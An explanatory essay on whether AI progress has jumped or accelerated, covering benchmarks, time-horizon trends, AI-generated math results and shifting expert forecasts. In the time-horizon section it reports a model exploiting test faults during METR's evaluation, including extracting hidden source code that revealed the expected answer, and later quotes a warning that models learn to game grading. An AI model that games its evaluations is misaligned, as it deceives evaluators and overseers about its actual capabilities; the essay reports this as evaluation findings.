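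AI progress could accelerate very quickly without a jump. If AI improved at twice its old pace for a year and the pace then doubled annually, three years would bring 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 years of progress at the old pace. AI would then be 11 years ahead of its old trend, even though no single advance had caused the lead. A new method, whether invented by a person or an AI, might still cause a jump, but the AI research measured so far consists mostly of combining and tuning methods people already know.

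## Has recent AI progress broken its trends?

AI Impacts searched 21 areas for jumps, including two kinds of AI, chess programs and image recognition, and found no jump of ten years in either. AI has improved much faster since the group finished in 2020. Scores on some tests have gone from almost zero to almost perfect within eighteen months, and longer records suggest that progress became two or three times as fast around 2024. This is still not a jump by AI Impacts' definition, which suits slow technologies better than fast ones.

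### Chess and image recognition

The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays chess programs against each other on standard hardware and publishes their Elo ratings. A player rated 400 Elo points above another should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* compares the best program's rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 with a linear trend.

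The one notable jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress. Around then, the association moved some programs to a much faster computer, and a new program, Deep Rybka 3, overtook the previous leader. Ratings also rose sharply on other lists whose hardware hadn't changed, so software probably caused part of the jump.

The most famous event in computer chess, the defeat of world champion Garry Kasparov by IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, fell in the middle of this smooth stretch. Programs had been gaining on people for half a century, though the press treated the win as a turning point. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the human range at about 800 Elo for a beginner to a record of 2,882. Crossing that range in half a century works out to roughly 40 points a year. However, Deep Blue was a purpose-built machine, and a list of programs on standard hardware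 would not show a leap by such a machine.

The record for image recognition is much shorter. ImageNet, an annual contest to label photographs, began in 2010. The best entries mislabelled 28.2% of images that year and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network that helped make deep learning popular, mislabelled 16.4%.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the error rate on three scales. AlexNet was three years ahead of the trend in the error rate itself, four years ahead in its logarithm and six years ahead in its reciprocal. The paper considers the last two scales more plausible, because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. But there were only two earlier data points, too few to determine the shape of the trend.

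On the first scale, a ten-year jump was impossible. The error rate had been falling by 2.4 points a year, so even a program that labelled every image correctly would have been 25.8 / 2.4 − 1 = 9.75 years ahead of the trend.

### From almost zero to almost perfect

Three newer tests have the same weakness, although the rises are far steeper. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles with coloured grids, where the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3. In ARC-AGI-3, the AI has to explore small game-like environments without instructions. When the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1% (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The third test gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's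 (Mazeika and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025).

| Test | Early score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted to OpenAI's models | no score | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

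Mowshowitz quotes the November ARC results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026). The freelance figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Test conditions affect these scores. GPT-6.2 Astra gained almost 30 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a change in the setup around it. Claude Fable 5.2 ran at a high effort setting on the freelance projects, where two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%. The rise in scores on freelance projects is also very recent. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026) still described AI as failing at 95% or more of remote freelance projects.

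None of these tests is old enough to show what ten years of ordinary progress would look like. AI Impacts' formula would still produce a number, but tiny differences between the early scores would determine it. Suppose the best ARC-AGI-2 score had risen from 1% to 3% in the year before May 2025. At two points a year, a score of 95.8% would be about 45 years ahead of the trend. If the best score had instead risen from 2% to 3%, the lead would be 91 years. A model can easily gain or lose one point by luck. Comparing only the first and last scores also leaves out the models that came in between.

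Percentages make progress look more abrupt than it is, because they can't go below 0 or above 100. Chess ratings show how this works. Imagine a program that gains exactly 350 Elo points every six months and always plays the same opponent, who starts 600 points ahead. Its expected share of the points goes like this:

| Months | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating compared with the opponent | −600 | −250 | +100 | +450 | +800 |
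| Expected share of points | 3% | 19% | 64% | 93% | 99% |

The program improves at a constant pace, but its score seems to stall, surge and stall again. The score takes eighteen months to rise from 3% to 93%, about as long as AI took to master ARC-AGI-2. So the ARC-AGI-2 scores are compatible with very fast, smooth progress, though they don't prove that it was smooth.

Converting the scores to the same chess-style scale also shrinks the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and its rivals on the freelance projects. On that scale, the step from 21% to 41% is a little under a third of the distance from 2.5% to 41%.

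### How long a task can AI complete?

METR avoids the ceiling by measuring how long a task AI can complete. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. The length is how long the task takes a human expert, and AI agents are usually several times faster. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they are tidier than most paid work. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the model's horizon, then:

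chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *β* describes how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds at half of the 12-hour tasks and 80% of the 3-hour ones.

In METR's first data, the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and remeasured 14 models.

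| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizon has grown faster in recent years on both sets of tasks, but how much faster depends on the set. Switching to the new tasks by itself made the trend steeper, because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

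Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the doubling time since 2023 was about 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158), based on METR's data file as of October 2026. The longest horizon in the file was about 17.4 hours, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026. GPT-4's horizon in March 2023 was 3.5 minutes, so the record doubled about eight times in three years. At the older seven-month pace, this would have taken almost four and a half years, so Mythos Preview was about 16 months ahead of that trend.

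A ten-year jump in this metric is hard to imagine. At one doubling every 129 days, ten years contain about 28 doublings, which multiply the horizon by more than 300 million. Immediately after a model with a five-hour horizon, the next model would have to complete tasks that take a person about 800,000 working years. AI Impacts' threshold works well for bridges, whose record grew by about twelve feet a year. In a field that changes as fast as AI, an advance could disrupt everybody's plans and still be only a year or two ahead of the trend.

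The measure has now almost reached its limit. METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable, and Metavert notes that only five of the tasks are that long. Models have also begun to exploit faults in the tests. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model did this more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

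The estimated horizon was 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. The gap between the lowest and the highest equals about 19 months of progress at the recent pace, so the choice of scoring method could hide or create a larger jump than any model has clearly made. Based on other test results, METR believed that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

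### Surges or gradual gains?

MIT FutureTech pointed out that, on METR's evidence, AI can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. If the same happened across the economy, it could take workers by surprise. MIT FutureTech presented its own research as overturning the view that AI improves in sudden surges and showing broader, more gradual gains.

METR's formula shows how one steady trend could look like either. For a task of fixed length, the chance of success rises from 20% to 80% in:

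time = (4 / *β*) × doubling time

According to Metavert, recent models' 80% horizons are four to ten times shorter than their 50% horizons, which puts *β* between about 0.6 and 1. With a doubling time of 129 days, the rise takes 17 to 28 months. Someone whose job consisted of such tasks would experience that as a surge.

But the length of a task may matter less in other jobs, where success also depends on knowing the client or judging what a vague request means. If *β* were 0.3, the same rise would take almost five years, and workers would see AI improve a little at many tasks at once. The underlying trend doesn't break in either case, but the slower rise gives people more warning. A worker who sees AI succeed at 20% of a task would have about five years to adjust instead of one or two.

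### Did progress change speed?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one capabilities index. The index works rather like chess ratings, with tests in place of opponents, and models gain more from doing well on hard tests. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In September 2026, Epoch AI's Alexander Barry and Jaeho Lee reported a record of 166 for GPT-6 Astra.

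In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The record has since risen by 14 points a year. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year.

The first reasoning models were also a small jump. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 fifteen months later, a gain of about 3 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini then scored 136.6 in September 2024. By AI Impacts' method:

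jump = (136.6 − 130) / 3.0 − 0.2 ≈ 2 years

At 6 points a year, the jump would equal less than one year of progress. The faster pace since then has mattered more. By September 2026 the record was about four years ahead of a 6-point trend and almost ten years ahead of a 3-point trend, although no single model had moved it far.

Fitting curves to past data is a weak test of whether the pace of progress changed, because a curve with more bends always fits that data better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted later scores. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, compared the curve's predictions with scores from the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

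Three of the four measures (the capabilities index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests) showed strong evidence that progress had sped up. A separate straight line for reasoning models fit the data best. It started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. But several curves that keep bending upwards fit nearly as well, so the data don't show whether AI progress switched once to a faster steady pace or is still accelerating. The two possibilities lead to very different forecasts.

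The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It is a set of unusual machine-learning problems that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. Also, only about a year of data came from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change.

Epoch AI adds that the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes it easier to train models on them. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without clear right answers. The Remote Labor Index is one sign that progress on those tasks has also been fast, though the index has existed for only a year.

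The date of the change is also uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put it in April 2024 for the capabilities index and in October 2024 for METR's measure. If April is right, progress sped up five months before the first reasoning models, so they can't be the whole explanation. Epoch AI acknowledges that looking for a single turning point may work badly if the acceleration was more gradual.

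In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd asks whether a further speed-up has begun. He warns that one striking result on agentic tasks may reflect an unusually large increase in the computing power used for training, which developers could not keep repeating. He also thought that AI had made its own researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly. METR's November assessment of Anthropic attributed most of a roughly twofold speed-up to AI, which is evidence against that last claim.

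### Is there a scale for AI ability?

A deeper objection, from Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that graphs of AI ability have no good vertical axis. One degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but a step from 150 to 151 on an index need not be the same improvement as a step from 130 to 131. If this is right, the tests can show which model is better but not by how much, and words such as "leap" and "acceleration" have no clear meaning.

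The objection applies more strongly to AI than to bridges, which builders can measure in feet, but it does not make the trends useless. If the trends in several measures with different scales all bend at around the same time, a quirk of one scale is a less likely explanation. Most of the four that Epoch AI compared did, although the measures partly overlap in focus.

Epoch AI found that the best model with freely downloadable weights performed as well on cybersecurity tests as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. This lag doesn't depend on the scale used for the scores, but it can't show whether progress in the leading models has sped up, because there are no models ahead of them to compare them with.

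*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) proposes a more ambitious test for acceleration. It looks for a positive third derivative, which means that acceleration is itself increasing. On simulated data, Orban's detector caught 85% to 95% of such cases, with false alarms in 5% to 15% of the others. But ordinary exponential growth also has a positive third derivative: if ability is *e*^(*kt*), with *k* above zero, its third derivative is *k*³*e*^(*kt*), which is always positive. A positive value therefore can't distinguish a new, faster kind of growth from the steady doubling that METR had already found.

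### A forecast of a plateau

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data might instead show progress slowing. They fitted an S-curve to the data, which rises faster and faster until its inflection point and then flattens. On their best fit, AI passed that point on 6 June 2025.

Ge and colleagues' result differs from METR's partly because the two measured errors differently. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the error in minutes, so a 10% error counts as 18 minutes for a three-hour horizon but only half a minute for a five-minute one. Their curve therefore depends mainly on the latest models. METR rejects S-curve fits because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different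 ceilings.

Later results have refuted the simple curve. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR's estimates at the time for models from April and July 2025 were 94 and 109 minutes, which implies a ceiling of about three and a half hours. Raising that by 55%, the largest increase METR's new tasks produced for a recent model, gives little more than five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the same week as the paper, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Mythos Preview followed at 17.4 hours, and even the bottom of its confidence interval was 8.5 hours.

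Ge and colleagues also proposed a more careful model, which treats a model's horizon as the product of two technologies:

horizon = base ability × (1 + *c* × reasoning ability)

Each ability follows its own S-curve, and *c* is a constant. When one curve flattens, the other can drive growth, so successive S-curves can look like exponential growth as long as new ones keep starting. They estimated that base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. Their forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

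By then METR could no longer measure the best models reliably, so we can't test this version directly with its data. Other measures show no sign of a plateau. The capabilities index rose from about 162 in June to 166 in September, close to its usual pace of 14 points a year, and most of the gain on the freelance projects came after April.

The two-part model would still be hard to disprove, because Ge and colleagues said that another breakthrough could keep progress going. They presented the model as a plausible alternative rather than a firm prediction, to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were. Its more lasting point is that a smooth trend may depend on a continued supply of new ideas, which nobody can guarantee.

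### A thousand years or thirteen?

AI can also cause a jump in another field. Mathematicians have spent decades looking for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary method takes about *n*³ steps for two grids with *n* rows and *n* columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. By applying this method repeatedly to larger grids, he cut the exponent from 3 to log₂7, or about 2.8074.

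According to Wikipedia's *Computational complexity of matrix multiplication*, Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd lowered the matrix multiplication exponent to 2.3755 in 1990, and increasingly complicated improvements over the next 34 years lowered it only to 2.3713. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25 (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

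AI Impacts has not studied this metric, but anyone can apply its linear formula to the records. Starting the trend in 1990 gives:

yearly fall = (2.3755 − 2.3713) / 34 ≈ 0.00012

jump = (2.3713 − 2.25) / 0.00012 − 2 ≈ 1,000 years

Starting with Strassen's method gives:

yearly fall = (2.8074 − 2.3713) / 55 ≈ 0.0079

jump = (2.3713 − 2.25) / 0.0079 − 2 ≈ 13 years

The result counts as a discontinuity with either starting date, but changing the date makes it about 75 times as large. The starting date also matters if we assume a different shape for the trend. No method can have an exponent below 2, because it has to write down *n*² answers, so we could assume that the distance above 2 shrinks by a constant percentage each year. The lead is then about 1,200 years if the trend starts in 1990 and 26 years if it starts in 1969.

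Both dates are defensible. Progress clearly slowed after 1990, and the new result lowered the exponent about 29 times as far as the previous 34 years of work had. Someone who had watched only that period would have had no reason to expect it. But Coppersmith and Winograd's advance was nearly as large, lowering the exponent from 2.479. Over the whole history, the new result looks more like a return to an old pattern of big steps after long waits.

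This trend ended in November, when OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that no method can do better than 9/4. Many researchers had expected the true answer to be 2. So unlike some of the jumps in AI Impacts' collection, this one can't be the start of faster progress on its metric.

The practical gain is also much smaller than a thousand years suggests. For grids with 10,000 rows, lowering the exponent from 2.3713 to 2.25 cuts the number of steps to about a third, ignoring any fixed overheads of the new method. The example is also a poor guide to how often AI causes such jumps, because it is one of the year's most striking results.

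### How old was the problem?

AI solved several other famous problems in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP that had been open since the late 1970s. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow called this the most important result of the year so far in computational complexity. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, appeared in November.

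The size of a jump depends on how much longer people would have had to wait for the result without AI. A problem's age, which is 35 years for the first problem and 167 for the last, only shows how long they had already waited. If mathematicians would have proved a century-old conjecture next year anyway, an AI that proves it today is one year early. The local smoothing result also settled, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before, so they were still making progress on the problem.

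A simple model shows why the age of an open problem may matter little. Suppose mathematicians have a 2% chance of solving a certain problem each year, however long it has been open. The expected remaining wait is 50 years, whether the problem dates from 1859 or 1991. In practice, an old problem may be harder than average, as many failed attempts would suggest, or it may have attracted little attention.

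A yes-or-no result also has no earlier records to draw a trend from. A better metric would be how many problems from a fixed list people solve each year. If they normally solved two a year from a list of 100, solving 12 in one year would put them five years ahead of the trend, and a ten-year jump would take 22. Somebody would have to choose the list beforehand, because one drawn up afterwards would favour problems AI had solved and leave out those it had not, such as P versus NP.

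The timing of the results is therefore better evidence than the age of the problems. On 16 October, an Anthropic model found the central idea of a method that overturned a widely used assumption about the difficulty of logic problems, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof on 18 October, and the proofs of VP ≠ VNP and the limit on matrix multiplication followed within six weeks. Even without a list of problems chosen in advance, so many major results in so short a time suggest that the pace of mathematics has changed, though they can't show by how many years.

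## How have people reacted to the speed of AI progress?

AI researchers surveyed in the summer of 2022 gave even odds that machines would be able to do every human task by 2060. In a second survey, in October 2023, the date was 2047. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports both surveys. The second had 2,778 respondents, nearly four times as many as the first, and all of them had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals.

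In a 2016 survey, AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. In the 2022 survey, the date was almost the same, 2060. Little more than a year later, it had moved up to 2047. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys.

### How much do the dates depend on the question?

In 2023, the wording of the question changed people's answers more than a year of news did. The table shows how far away respondents thought human-level AI was for each wording.

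| Question put to researchers in 2023 | Years away |
|---|---|
| In what year will the chance that AI can do every task reach 50%? | 17 |
| What is the chance that AI can do every task in 10, 20 or 50 years? | 34 |
| Every task, both groups' answers combined | 24 |
| Every occupation, both groups' answers combined | 93 |
| How much of the way to human level has your own field come since you joined it? | 19 |

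Researchers predicted that AI would be able to do every job 69 years after it could do every task, even though an AI that can do every task can presumably do every job. Before answering the question about all jobs, they had to consider particular ones, such as surgeon, and name one that would be among the last to be automated. This may have made the obstacles more vivid, but Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for the gap.

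Any single date from the survey is therefore hard to trust. The shift between 2022 and 2023 is better evidence, because the questions hardly changed and both ways of asking about tasks gave a shorter wait than the combined answer from 2022. But the shift is oddly large, given that researchers expected 32 specific tasks to arrive only one year earlier on average. If a task ten years away comes a year closer, the same proportional change would bring a milestone 38 years away about four years closer, but researchers moved it 13 years closer. A change in their general mood about AI may explain part of the shift.

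These answers are dated, since the researchers gave them almost a year before the first reasoning models. Grace ran another round in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed its results as "coming soon" in October 2025. About 15% of the people invited in 2023 took part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Grace tried to limit this by paying participants and describing the topic only vaguely in the invitation.

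### Which way did forecasters miss?

Some short-term forecasts of AI progress can already be checked, unlike forecasts of human-level AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on subjects such as AI and climate, and others were superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. In July 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%.

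Both groups also underestimated AI on three tests of language models. On average across all four questions, the superforecasters had given the actual outcome a 9.7% chance, and the experts 24.6%. The four misses are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, because general improvement in language models probably caused them all.

The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

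On the 38 questions that had an answer by then, individual forecasters did no better than the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Combining everyone's forecasts helped a lot, but still did no better than extending the trend.

A later group's forecasts were much more accurate. At the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly followers of the AI Digest, a website about AI, forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Half of them expected AI to do every human task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

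| Measure at the end of 2025 | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Real software bugs fixed | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity challenges | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
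| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These people expected faster progress than almost anyone else, and they still underestimated revenue by nearly half. But they overestimated progress in fixing software bugs and how much the public would worry. Those who expected human-level AI before 2030 were no more accurate than the others.

Overestimates are easiest to find among famous people. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September, and four had failed:

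- Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025

The site features the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average. A prediction can also miss its deadline and still be right about the direction of change. For example, AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, Amodei's company.

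Researchers as a group have also been too optimistic at times. Grace's 2016 survey asked about 18 tasks, and by 2023 researchers expected 15 of them to be achieved later than they had expected in 2016. Forecasts about particular tasks and deadlines therefore have a mixed record, but most of the wrong forecasts since 2022 about how well the best models would do in tests have been underestimates.

In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, but another quarter gave it only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came the next year.

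### What do people close to the work expect now?

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). In April he had thought AGI very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five years, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻. The late end of his range therefore moved from mid-2031 to late 2029 in about four months.

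In November Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The same month, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), the worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. Christiano is the main defender of a gradual takeoff, so the warning doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

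A broader panel expects a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists and superforecasters each month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050. The overall probability, which includes the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

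The panel and Hassabis define AGI differently, which explains some of the gap between their forecasts. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals at almost all the work in every desk job, at no more than five times what they cost. But that difference can hardly explain a gap of three decades. Hassabis and Legg have seen models that outsiders haven't, and they also work for a company that benefits when people believe AGI is near. Christiano's forecast is a warning about the technology, so a sales motive is less likely.

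Repeated revisions in the same direction can suggest that forecasts are biased. Someone who can tell that next year's forecast will be earlier than this year's should move it now, so an unbiased forecast shouldn't drift predictably. In a year when AGI doesn't arrive, the forecast date should on average slip slightly later. The researchers in Grace's survey instead moved their forecasts earlier in 2023, as Hassabis did in 2026. These few revisions all responded to the same news, though, and could still be chance.

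The panel has also raised its rating of AI's likely effect by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Over nine months the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, though most individuals' ratings barely changed.

### Extend the trend or wait for the effects?

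People who look at the same graphs of AI progress disagree about how much to trust them. Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) sides with those who extrapolate. It compares ChatGPT's arrival to the sea drawing back before a tsunami, and attributes repeated underestimates of AI progress to a failure to recognize exponential growth. Its example is a forecast by Ge and colleagues that AI's time horizon would level off, which results from new models contradicted almost immediately.

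The Forecasting Research Institute's panel supplies another example. In April 2026 the best model could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert gave even odds that a model would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030, the superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings:

at one doubling every 129 days: 2.4 × 129 ≈ 310 days, or early 2027

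at one doubling every 196 days: 2.4 × 196 ≈ 470 days, or August 2027

This assumes that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon that METR usually reports. Even at the slower of METR's two rates, the experts' date is more than two years later than the trend implies. They also predicted 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, so their forecasts imply little more than one doubling over the following three years. They evidently expected growth to slow soon. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

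People who wait for observed effects can argue that test scores don't measure AI's effects on the world. The 2025 forecasters predicted most test scores well but were less accurate about real-world outcomes. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models become more impressive at the rate that people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate that people with long timelines predict. Radiologists, for example, still have jobs. Narayanan's view of AI as a normal technology is based on a similar distinction between what a system can do and what people and organisations do with it.

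The economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate shows what happens when a forecaster stays close to what is already measurable. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, reconstructs the calculation. Language models could affect about 20% of work, and automation would pay for itself in 23% of that. Costs on those tasks would fall by about 15%, which makes them about 17.6% more productive:

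gain in output = 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.176 ≈ 0.8%

Acemoglu himself estimated a gain of 0.7% over ten years. The result depends mainly on the first two numbers, which describe AI at the time. If both rose to 80% and nothing else changed, the gain would be about 11%.

Erdil thinks the low figure is reasonable for slightly better versions of existing language models, but expects AI to learn over ten years to do tasks it can't do at all today. A 2016 list of what AI could do didn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions. Erdil argues that extending a trend works for tasks AI has begun to do, but is almost useless for tasks it can't do yet, where the human brain is a better guide.

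Erdil offers a rough version of that reasoning. Evolution's search for the brain's learning method can't have used more than about 10⁴⁵ computing operations, and AI developers had used perhaps 10³⁰ at most, which leaves a gap of 15 factors of ten. Erdil assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall anywhere in that gap. If developers multiply their total by 1,000 by 2030, they cover three of the 15 factors, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this because the model may be wrong, but thinks the true chance is higher because developers don't have to divide their computing power as evolution did.

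According to Epoch AI, Erdil has also argued publicly that human-level AI is decades away, so the dispute isn't simply between people who expect AGI soon and people who don't. It is partly about whether it is worse to react too late or to react unnecessarily. If the time horizon doubles every 129 days and effects take a year to show up in statistics, anyone who relies on those statistics is looking at the effects of models with about a seventh of the latest horizon. But someone who acts on every trend will sometimes prepare for a change that doesn't come.

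Personal feelings distort both approaches. In *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress* (2025), the journalist Kelsey Piper reviewed predictions for 2025 and found that those based on liking or disliking AI had done badly. People who hated AI tended to assume it must be useless, which doesn't follow.

### When it is your own field

Unlike Sputnik, AI is changing some people's own work, including that of young mathematicians. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

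Almost all the survey respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, and the autumn's most famous proofs came even later. Respondents were therefore reacting to a much smaller change than the one that followed, and the share might well be higher now.

If the 268 were a random sample, the margin of error on the 70% would be at most about six points. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, though, and that is the larger source of uncertainty. The 70% also includes everyone whose chances had fallen by any amount, so someone who went from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who had decided to leave. How many actually leave will be clear only after a few years of hiring and resignations.

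Professional forecasters have had a similar experience. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He reversed that judgment a year later in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). AI agents held five of the top ten places in a forecasting competition that August, including first. De Neufville had also begun working with a company that makes such agents, so he had changed his behaviour as well as his opinion, though this work may bias his judgment.

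Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went on paternity leave in November 2025 and came back in late February. In the meantime, the company had released a new model, and some colleagues had stopped writing code and now managed the AI that wrote it. Clark had played with the model at home, but says in *Import AI 458* (2026) that this had not conveyed how much it had changed the company. Someone who is away for three months comes back with the old idea of normal, while colleagues have adjusted theirs week by week.

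Anthropic's staff have also changed how they work and hire. Clark reports that they now spend more effort checking AI's work and that some teams expect to hire a different number of people. Clark also says the company looks for young recruits who grew up with language models and very experienced people who can think of ambitious projects. This is one company's account of its own product, and few employers have as much reason to use it.

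### What does the public say, and what does it do?

The public expects less benefit and less harm from AI than experts do. The table combines the panel's spring survey with May and June data from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). A major harm event is one in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
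|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected impact by 2040 (8 = technology of the century) | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
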